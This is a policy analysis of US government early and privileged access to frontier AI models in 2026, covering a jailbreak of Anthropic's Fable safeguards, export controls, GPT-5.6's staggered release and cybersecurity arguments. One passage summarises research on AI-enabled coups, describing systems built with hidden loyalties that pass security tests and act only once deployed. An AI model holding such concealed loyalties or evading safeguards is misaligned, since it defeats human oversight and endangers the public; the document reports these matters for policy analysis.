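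Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask.

Officials complained mostly about Anthropic's attitude. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Another source told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

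On the available evidence, Anthropic's account of the danger is more convincing. If a small, cheap model can write the same exploit code, attackers gained very little from the jailbreak. Most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, but other researchers could repeat the comparison fairly easily if they had the Amazon report. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government has not published a technical case.

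Officials were right that Anthropic could have fixed the flaw. In under three weeks it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during everyday coding.

Besides the jailbreak, concern about China may have been a reason for the directive. A rule based on nationality fits that concern better than it fits the jailbreak, which an American criminal could use as easily as a foreign one. Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) that officials were concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Officials also feared that Chinese developers might copy the model by training on its answers.

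### How access came back

Access returned in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to have Mythos 5. An annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, that no longer needed a license. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model. The letter did not cover Fable.

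The government lifted the controls entirely on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after going offline. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome an "uneasy truce". Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for the rest of its Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

Anthropic also promised to give chosen government partners expanded early access to any future model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It will assign technical staff to work with the government's evaluators and set aside computing power for their research. The stated purpose is testing rather than use. Officials would measure the model's abilities and test its safeguards before a broad release.

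Some of these commitments build on nearly two years of earlier cooperation, and others are new. Anthropic made them public on the day the government lifted the controls, and a company under such controls has little room to refuse. Lutnick's June 26 letter had already cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on releases.

### GPT-5.6: six weeks from first preview to public release

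OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices, Cairncross's and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Earlier in June, an administration official had said that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. The administration first wanted the government's national security systems to be "hardened enough". The classified threshold did not exist yet, so Mythos seems to have served as the informal threshold.

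OpenAI's own results suggest that the comparison was reasonable. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws. Sol did not reach the highest danger level in OpenAI's internal framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

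| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days before public release |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 with the government | About 44 |
| June 24 | Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman | 15 |
| June 26 | About 20 companies got access in a limited preview | 13 |
| July 7 | OpenAI announced the launch date and began widening the preview worldwide | 2 |
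| July 9 | General release | 0 |

The early partners got access about a month after the government's first look, and the public got it 13 days later. The month is close to the 30 days in the executive order, although the framework was not ready and OpenAI had begun before Trump signed the order.

The 44-day figure probably overstates the government's lead. OpenAI wrote that it had previewed its "plans and the models' capabilities", and some of this happened in meetings, including Altman's at the White House in early June. A demonstration in a meeting is much less useful than a working copy. CAISI did test the model, but the companies and officials have not said when it first had hands-on access.

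The 13 days are a better measure of how long the request delayed public access, but they are also an upper limit, because OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release and planned to continue safety testing during the preview. It had not expected such tight limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company complied but said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, developers and cyber defenders.

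Accounts differ on who chose the early customers. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios reported that the government had approved each of them. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that, according to the company, OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback. These versions are compatible if OpenAI proposed the customers and officials could object. Nobody has said whether officials turned anyone down.

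It is equally unclear whether the administration approved the end of the preview. A source told Axios on July 7 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" after further tests by CAISI, for which OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted" and pointing to the order's language on licensing.

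The official was probably right about OpenAI legally, since the company had received a request, not an export directive. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department take its main rival's best model off the market, and critics were already calling the arrangement de facto licensing. The talks also affected the product. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He did not say what the changes were.

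In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it would continue to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity and biology capabilities for trusted defenders after the July 9 public release. It also estimated that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models.

### An unpublished framework and a new accord

The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, and the executive order doesn't require publication. There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them. There is less apparent reason to keep the access rules secret. Without them, outsiders cannot find out whether officials may use a model for their own work during the 30 days, who makes the final decision on trusted partners, or how long the partner stage can last. Outsiders also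 can't check whether agencies had a newly announced model first unless the developer or an official tells them.

Meanwhile, Anthropic made it easier for private defenders to get restricted capabilities. On October 6 it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply for models with fewer blocks. The program has three levels of access, and Glasswing's existing members moved into one called Specialized Access. Any qualifying security team could now apply, whereas in April a defender had needed a place on a list of about 50 organizations. The change reduced whatever advantage the agencies had over private defenders, though not over the general public.

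AI companies have since signed a broader set of voluntary commitments with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines concern how companies supervise themselves and don't change who gets access first under the June order.

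### Which episodes were government-first?

Only some of these events gave agencies a model to work with before the public had one.

| Episode | What agencies did | Type | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and Mythos Preview, by April 19 | Used it, for unknown purposes | Government-first for general ability; the hacking ability stayed restricted | At least 51 days until Fable 5 |
| CAISI and Mythos Preview, April | Reportedly tested it | Testing | No known delay |
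| CISA and Mythos Preview, June | Had access, but no clear guidance | Access for real work; no use reported | No known delay |
| Directive of June 12 | Gained no new model | Delay only | 19 days without Fable 5 |
| Mythos 5, from June 26 | Listed agencies could use it, as could listed companies | Restricted use by agencies and partners | Fable 5 returned on July 1 |
| GPT-5.6, May to July | Previewed and tested it | Pre-release testing, plus a delay | Up to 13 days |

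The NSA's use of Mythos Preview is the clearest case of actual government use ahead of the public, though the evidence for it comes from two anonymous sources. The case is also mixed, because the public never got Mythos Preview itself. In June, the public got the general abilities of that class of model through Fable 5, but not the hacking skills that made Mythos valuable to a spy agency. The Glasswing partners also had access to those skills.

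The government saw GPT-5.6 first, selected companies got it next and the public got it last, the same sequence as in the executive order. But no report describes an agency using the model for its own work before July 9. The clearest practical head start went to the companies in the preview, which could build with GPT-5.6 for 13 days before their competitors could.

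## The case for giving national-security agencies the strongest models first

Officials who want early access to the strongest models mostly cite cybersecurity. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called Mythos a "national security moment" and said the country needed it "to harden up systems across the government", according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. The June executive order, published in the Federal Register, promises to rapidly deploy "the best and most secure technology" against threats. Outside the administration, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called Mythos an "act now problem", though he also warned that the government's feud with Anthropic could harm national security.

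Supporters of early access argue that it would help to repair software before attackers can exploit it, recognize new dangers in time, and gain a military advantage. These arguments don't all justify the same arrangement.

### A head start for defenders

The first argument has four premises:

1. A new model can find serious software flaws that people have missed, sometimes for years.
2. Attackers will get a model about as good, but later.
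3. In the meantime, defenders can find many of the flaws, repair them and install the repairs.
4. National security agencies should be among the first defenders to get the model.

Few people dispute the first two. Breaking Defense's *Top Pentagon tech officials optimistic Mythos-style AI tools will improve cyber defense* (2026) reports that Michael expected OpenAI, xAI and Google to have models with similar hacking skills within "the next year or so". Some attackers were already using weaker tools. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that in May, Google confirmed the first known case of a criminal using AI to find a flaw and exploit it before any defender knew about it.

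The third premise is harder to establish because finding a flaw does not fix it. Someone has to check that the flaw is real, the software's maker has to write a patch (a corrected piece of code), and everyone who runs the software has to install the patch. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new, work out what the flaw was, and attack those who have not yet installed the patch.

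Attackers act on newly disclosed flaws much faster than most defenders do. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Its research also found that high-severity flaws were exploited within three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). A researcher told Axios that one attacker built a working exploit in nine hours (*AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, 2026).

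Organizations took a median of 43 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, up from 32 a year earlier, according to Verizon figures in IT Brew's *By the numbers*. The credit rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for such flaws and 107 days for others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The two studies use different data, but in both the typical organization took more than a month.

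Pentagon officials hope AI will speed up repairs too. Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary for cyber policy, said models like Mythos could find and fix bad code in "minutes to seconds". Models may eventually write patches that fast, but installing them on old military systems is a separate task, and Sutton told the same conference that the department has "a lot of tech debt and a lot of legacy systems", DefenseScoop reported.

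### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best evidence so far on whether a head start leads to repairs. Anthropic reported on May 22 that, after about a month, it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

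Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. These projects fixed flaws much more slowly. By late May Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

The backlog has since grown. On November 2, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, only 15 more fixes than in September, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The findings include every crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it, according to the glossary of Anthropic's dashboard (2026), so dividing fixes by findings gives a misleadingly low fix rate of about 0.6%. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers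 Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) lists 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers but that were still open. On those figures, which allow a fairer comparison, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

That is still a poor rate, and not every report deserved a fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and reviewed 34. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated six as minor. However, the 217 fixes do not include the partners' repairs to their own products, and Mozilla alone made 271 of those.

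Mozilla owned the code, so it could change Firefox as soon as it confirmed a flaw, while Anthropic had to persuade busy strangers to act. Business customers using Anthropic's Claude Security tool with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on public sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic said they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code.

Agencies own little of the software they run. If the NSA finds a flaw in Windows, it has to tell Microsoft and wait for the patch, like any other customer. For commercial software, giving the vendor the model early may protect an agency about as well as giving it to the agency.

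### What 30 days can achieve

In an illustrative case, a flaw takes 45 days to patch, including the time to install the patch widely, and defenders and attackers each find the flaw on the day they get similar models. If both sides start together, attackers can exploit the flaw for 45 days. If defenders start 30 days earlier, attackers can exploit it for 15 days, so the head start removes two-thirds of the exposure but doesn't let defenders finish in time. If defenders have the same head start but take 20 days to find the flaw, attackers can exploit it for 35 days.

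The table repeats the calculation with Moody's figures, again assuming that defenders find the flaw on the first day.

| Time to repair and install | Days open after a 30-day head start | Days open after a 120-day head start |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days (illustrative) | 15 | 0 |
| 87 days (median, flaws under attack) | 57 | 0 |
| 107 days (median, other flaws) | 77 | 0 |

These numbers make the defenders' position look better than it is. Half of all cases take longer than the median, and Moody's counts from a flaw's disclosure, which may come well after its discovery. The patch can also shorten the head start. Suppose the maker of the 45-day software publishes a patch on day 14, in line with Anthropic's two-week average. At Rapid7's average of three days, attackers could be exploiting the flaw by day 17, without the new model. The slowest users would then be exposed for 28 days rather than 15.

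The last column is there because attackers do not necessarily get a capability when the public gets a model. If the public version blocks hacking, as Fable does, most attackers have to wait for an equally strong model without such safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute, which Moody's cites, estimated that models anyone can download trail the frontier in hacking skill by four to seven months. If that estimate holds, strong safeguards on the public version do more for defenders than a 30-day government preview.

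Thirty days is therefore useful but short. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) makes a similar point, noting that officials would have to test the model, settle disagreements with its developer and begin rolling out fixes in that time. The May draft of the order would have allowed 90 days, slightly longer than Moody's 87-day median.

### Must the first defenders be spies?

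This arithmetic is the same for any defender. A hospital supplier or a software maintainer gets the same 30 days if the developer provides the model directly. The roughly 150 organizations that Anthropic added to Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In August, Anthropic built Mythos 5 into Claude Security and announced a $35 million fund for open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

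Direct access does not reach everyone. Just Security pointed out that many schools, hospitals and utilities can't afford advanced defenses or replace systems so old that no patches exist. But an NSA preview wouldn't help them either unless the agency shared what it found.

A better reply from supporters of agency access is that the government runs systems no outsider may scan. In June Senator Mark Warner said that Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, had told him Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. After social media users claimed that the model had "hacked the NSA", Tom's Hardware explained that the break-ins happened in an authorized internal test that combined Mythos with other tools. A US official gave the Associated Press a milder account, in which Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model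 found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports*. Even that is a good reason to let agencies scan their classified networks with the strongest models early.

Officials can also organize repairs on a scale that no company can. FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can't Afford To Botch* (2026) describes Gold Eagle, a joint effort with industry to coordinate finding and fixing flaws, which the administration announced on July 14. Lawfare reported that CISA was also considering cutting the default deadline for federal agencies to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting, from three weeks to as little as three days. In many cases, installing patches faster would help more than starting earlier. But for this work officials need reports of flaws and the authority to act on them, and they can have both without using the model first.

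The fourth premise therefore holds for classified networks. It supports giving agencies the model as early as other defenders, but not a month earlier.

### Flaws that an agency may want to keep

The NSA defends networks that often run the same software as the foreign networks it breaks into. If the agency reports a Windows flaw to Microsoft, the patch protects users in Beijing as well as in Washington, but keeping the flaw for espionage leaves both exposed.

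This has gone badly before. The NSA built an attack tool, EternalBlue, that exploited a Windows flaw it had kept secret. The tool leaked in April 2017, and a month later attackers used it in the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had published a patch about two months before WannaCry, but many organizations had not installed it.

Evidence on how the NSA uses Mythos is mixed. In the spring the agency was testing the model on Microsoft software, but officials didn't say which bugs it found or whether the NSA already knew of them, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help it use and adapt the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos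 for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. The Financial Times's sources did not know whether the engineers were helping with active operations.

Defenders of the NSA can point out that the government has a formal review, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies weigh disclosing a flaw against keeping it secret. Some flaws affect only equipment that Americans hardly use, so keeping them secret does the United States little harm. As strong models spread, rivals become more likely to find the same flaws, which gives the NSA more reason to disclose them.

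These are fair points, but outsiders cannot check individual decisions. The defensive argument justifies early access only to the extent that agencies report the flaws they find, and Section 3 of the June order does not require them to. A duty to report flaws by a fixed deadline, with narrow exceptions, would strengthen the argument more than extra days of access would.

### Seeing a danger before everyone else has it

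Michael has also given a reason that applies even if nothing gets fixed. Agencies use models like Mythos "to figure out what they can do", he said, so that the agencies can decide how to respond and which defenders to bring in. Officials hoped to identify threats "ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse" before GPT-5.6 was widely deployed, according to a Reuters report in teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6*.

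Proponents argue that officials can't prepare for a capability they haven't seen, and that release day is too late to start because adversaries can try the model that day too. They also argue that only people with classified knowledge can judge some of the dangers.

The first two premises are sound, but the last is true of only some dangers. A developer can't tell whether a model's answer about nuclear weapon design is correct without help from someone cleared to know the right answer, and only insiders could have tried Mythos on classified networks. But many dangers can be found and assessed without classified information. Amazon's researchers found the Fable jailbreak, and an independent expert assessed their report, apparently without needing any.

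Even if all three premises hold, they support letting agencies test the model, which agencies can do without using it for their own work. OpenAI's Sam Altman accepted this distinction in June, when he said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but objected to "the government picking the customers". The Congressional Research Service notes that the order directs agencies to assess how models could serve in defensive and offensive operations. Officials can assess offensive uses on a practice network, without attacking anyone.

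An advocate of early use could answer that practice networks are poor copies of real ones. The NSA would have learned much less from testing the model on a simulation than on classified systems, and once testers had found real vulnerabilities, it would have been absurd not to fix them. In this case, testing the model well also meant starting to use it for defense. That justifies letting agencies scan and repair their own systems with the model during the testing period, but not using it to spy or write intelligence reports.

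### Military advantage

The third argument is about beating rivals rather than protecting the public. It has three premises: soldiers and intelligence analysts do work that ordinary commercial products don't suit, such as reading secret documents; adapting and installing a model takes so long that an agency that waits for general release will always be behind; and adversaries will use similar models as soon as they can. According to the Financial Times, the people behind the NSA's reported use of Mythos reasoned that the United States needed an early advantage because rivals were sure to adopt such tools.

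Just before Anthropic announced Mythos, cybersecurity analyst Tom Uren made a related case in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* (2026). He argued that the NSA and US Cyber Command need access to models from all domestic AI companies because nobody knows which company will have the best hacking model next. This is a good argument for having several suppliers, but it does not by itself show that agencies should get those models before other customers.

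A developer can build special tools for agencies by adapting a model that is already on public sale, so the need for such tools doesn't justify giving agencies the strongest models first either. Much of the Pentagon's delay has come from its own approvals and old systems. Faster approval would help without disadvantaging anyone else.

But some of the approval and installation work can begin before a model is finished. If that work takes months, a developer could give agencies an early version so that they are ready on release day. This is the least disruptive form of priority because the public would not have to wait any longer. It could become government-first deployment if the agencies finished early and began using the model for real work.

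It is hard to say how much military advantage early access has brought. The Financial Times' sources expected Mythos to be useful for breaking into the networks of countries such as China and Iran, but they described no results. An agency would not publicize a successful break-in, so outsiders can infer little from the lack of reported results.

### How far the arguments reach toward government-only use

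Only the argument from military advantage gives a reason to keep a capability from the public altogether. A tool for breaking into networks is most useful when the targets do not have it. Once a developer releases the model widely, Chinese companies may be able to scan their own software and close the holes that the NSA was using. Governments usually restrict who can buy weapons, and Michael has included Mythos in a category of "cyber weapons", according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026).

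For a general flaw-finding model, this conflicts with the first argument. The skill that lets the NSA break into a foreign ministry's systems also lets a hospital's supplier find flaws in its own product. Keeping that skill inside the government would protect American spying but leave American hospitals more exposed. Michael does not appear to want that. He told the May conference that it was up to "the country, not just the government," to harden its systems, and the June order also allows for trusted partners. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting models may also draw money and political attention away from repairing weak infrastructure.

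Government-only use is easier to defend for a capability with almost no defensive or civilian value. If a developer fine-tuned a model to defeat one foreign air-defense system, for example, civilian users such as hospitals would lose nothing without it, and publishing the model would mostly help the system's owner fix its weaknesses.

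## The case against secret or privileged government access

Most critics of the June order accept that officials should examine dangerous models before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls such reviews "reasonable in principle", since governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. Critics object to the terms: what happens to a developer that refuses, who chooses the early users, how much power a few officials gain, and who has to wait for access.

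These complaints come from both parties' usual allies. The 28 groups that signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group.

### Is the program voluntary?

Section 3 of the order creates no license, but critics argue that a government can create one without passing a law if companies believe that releasing a model without permission will seriously hurt them. Adam Conner makes this argument in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. His main evidence is the export controls on Anthropic in June and OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 two weeks later. Conner calls the controls "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". Congress has never authorized a license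 for AI models, so in his view the administration has built a licensing system without a statute.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reached the same conclusion earlier. Its June 26 post, *What Should Be Done* (2026), describes the order as an involuntary preapproval system and adds that nobody, apparently not even the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. AI developers therefore have to guess what will satisfy officials, which is worse than an ordinary licensing system such as drug approval, where companies know what kind of trial results to submit.

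Informal pressure is also hard to challenge in court because a company that agrees to a request has no order to contest. By contrast, judges would have blocked a mandatory permit at once if the president had imposed one without statutory authority, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*.

A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit has produced some evidence of how the program works. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four agencies on September 1, seeking the framework, the identity of the trusted partners and the program's legal basis. On October 30 the government listed 30 relevant records and withheld them all, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It described 28 of them as messages to AI companies naming partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The messages date from June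 25 to September 17. The last came ten weeks after GPT-5.6 went on general release, so officials were probably clearing partners for other models too. The only record the government identified on the program's legal basis was a May draft of the executive order, which includes a discussion of legal authority with Justice Department lawyers.

The administration's defenders can answer that the reviews were short and the models came out. The public waited at most 13 days for GPT-5.6, and Fable 5 returned after 19 days. The directive against Anthropic also rested on existing export law, although Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says the government had never used that authority to control access to an AI model. Conner concedes that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them.

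But a short wait only makes a license less burdensome. Whether the program is voluntary depends on what happens to a developer that says no. When Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable, the government issued a binding order the same day. The framework did not exist yet, and the dispute was about an alleged security flaw, so this is imperfect evidence of how officials would treat a company that simply declined a review. No developer is publicly known to have declined one. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, warned that participation might be "closer to de facto mandatory in practice". The critics' description is fair for June and July, at least.

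### Secret criteria and the fear of favoritism

Early access to a strong model is valuable to a business, and for a bank or hospital it can also mean better security. If officials help decide who gets it, and nobody outside can see their criteria, they can reward friends and punish critics with little risk of discovery. Conner imagines the administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. He also imagines a president holding back one company's model while a rival that his family has invested in goes ahead with its own.

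Just Security describes the order as part of a wider pattern of governing through "chokepoints", which are points in a network that everyone has to pass through and that officials can open to allies and close to opponents. The article says one law firm advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. This is sensible advice when there are no published criteria, but it favors companies that already have contacts in Washington. The Brennan Center adds that some AI developers gave large sums to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation.

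None of these critics documents a case in which officials granted or refused early access for political reasons, and Conner's election example is hypothetical. The closest thing to proven abuse is a federal judge's conclusion that the Pentagon acted unconstitutionally when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That ruling shows that officials were willing to punish an AI company unlawfully, but it concerned military contracts, not the choice of trusted partners. The absence of known cases is weak evidence that officials have behaved well, because the 28 withheld messages are the records most likely to reveal favoritism.

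The government says it is withholding the messages because the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. This supports OpenAI's account that it proposed the names for GPT-5.6 and officials responded. It also narrows the worry somewhat, because officials working from a company's list can easily remove a customer they dislike but would have to pressure the developer to add one they favor.

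Secrecy is easier to justify for the tests themselves. Developers who knew the tests could train their models to pass them, and a detailed test of whether a model can break into a power company's control systems would also be useful to an attacker. The critics mostly agree. Protect Democracy is not asking for the classified benchmarks or the exact threshold, and the coalition accepts that the government may withhold some portions for security.

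Critics of secret access want the review procedure made public. De Mooy points to export rules for encryption, under which the government for decades published the key lengths that triggered controls but kept its assessment methods classified. A company could check whether its product was covered without learning how the government broke codes. For AI, officials could similarly publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review. De Mooy is wary of relying only on the amount of computation used in training, a common published threshold, because later fine-tuning can add dangerous skills with little extra computation.

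The government has also been inconsistent about how secret the procedure is. In August a White House official suggested to Axios that the framework was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In October the government withheld the seven-page framework partly under the exemption for national security information, which covers only properly classified records. Either officials classified the document later, or one of these positions is wrong. Executives from several companies have already discussed the framework with officials, and it is hard to believe that all seven pages would help an attacker.

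### How exclusive access could concentrate power

Some critics worry less about favors than about what a president could do with a very capable system that nobody else has. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and two colleagues at the research organization Forethought, describes how a leader might use such a system to seize power. The paper starts from the premise that a leader who wants to seize power, or to stay in office after losing an election, needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and can be stopped if enough of them refuse.

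The paper describes three ways in which AI much more capable than today's could remove this check:

- **Replacing people.** A leader could hand the work of soldiers and officials to AI systems that obey only the leader.
- **Hidden loyalties.** People who build a system could make it secretly loyal to themselves. It would pass security tests and act on that loyalty only once it was in use, for example in military robots.
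- **Exclusive access.** A small group could be the only users of superhuman skill in hacking, weapons design, strategy or persuasion, and could use it to gain power until nobody was able to stop them.

Exclusive access is most relevant to the June order. Today, if a president wanted to read a rival campaign's email, some skilled people at an agency would have to agree to break in, and any of them could refuse or tell a reporter. If a model could do the whole job, a few loyal aides would be enough. The campaign's security staff would also be less likely to find the security flaw first if they couldn't get a model of similar strength.

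A group could gain lasting power this way only if its model were far better than anything its opponents had, it kept the model to itself, and its lead lasted long enough to exploit. Nothing publicly known in 2026 meets these conditions. The NSA was never the only user of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had a model of roughly similar hacking skill within three months.

Just Security notes that, under the order's wording, the government and a developer could agree to keep a model among trusted partners and never release it broadly. Thirty days of exclusive use is probably too short to change who holds power in a country, but years of it might be long enough.

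Defenders of government access argue persuasively that if the state can't see the most capable systems, unelected company executives will control them instead. Davidson and his colleagues share this concern, and they count the heads of AI companies among the possible plotters. They recommend sharing the strongest systems among several parties, checking models for hidden loyalties, setting rules for government use, and buying AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Their argument is a reason to prevent any one group, in the White House or at a company, from being the sole user.

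This argument supports government access with more overseers. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). Section 3 instead leaves the central decision to the NSA's director and gives Congress and the courts no role.

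### Allies, small firms and open-source developers

The critics' complaint that allies are excluded is the best documented, because the June directive cut off users in allied countries too. RUSI argues that allied governments and companies learned from the episode that they could lose a frontier model overnight, and it expects some to respond by trying to build their own. In June the European Commission announced a package to strengthen Europe's own technology, and British companies including BAE Systems announced a plan for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Other countries may turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and no foreign government can switch off. Many of the best are Chinese, and Singapore's national program already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

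The European and British plans must have been under way before the directive, so it can at most have reinforced them. The US government lifted the controls within three weeks. Still, a hospital that builds its systems around a model needs to know that the model will still be available next month, and a brief cutoff is enough to raise doubts about that.

Allied governments do not know what access they will have under the new framework either. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) lists as unresolved whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had access to Mythos Preview in April, when Anthropic decided for itself who could use the model. If the institute counts as one of the "other trusted partners" in the executive order, it could now have to wait up to 30 days longer than US agencies for a covered model.

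American companies outside the leading group have a different complaint. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its talks on the framework. The coalition fears regulatory capture, in which the companies subject to a rule shape it for their own benefit.

How much these developers lose depends on details that officials have not published. Nolan reports that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks. A source familiar with the August briefing told her that nobody had clearly defined either condition. Open-weight developers may benefit from releasing models without the 30-day delay, but they may lose customers who come to see government review as a seal of approval. The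 exemption is strange on security grounds, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release and the Chinese models that worry Washington most are exempt. In August, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials were reconsidering the exemption.

Privileged access can put small companies that use AI models at a disadvantage. A small security firm left off the partner list has to compete with firms that may have had the newest model for weeks. A defender could reasonably say that small developers don't need a seat in talks about rules that apply only to the most powerful models, but that doesn't answer the concern for companies that use those models. Nobody has measured this harm. It has probably been small so far because the GPT-5.6 preview was short, but the next preview could last much longer.

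### How the European Union asks for access

European law shows that a government can demand access to a model under published rules. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information and documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Requests under either article must state their legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.

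| | EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Executive Order 14409, Section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Published legislation | An executive order that invokes no statute for the program |
| Models covered | General-purpose models, with extra duties above a published computing threshold | Models above a classified threshold of hacking ability |
| Can the developer refuse? | No, the Commission can fine it | Yes, on paper |
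| Who gets access | The AI Office or experts it appoints | The "Federal Government" |
| Purpose | Checking compliance and investigating serious risks | Not stated |
| Timing | Not tied to a release date | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners |

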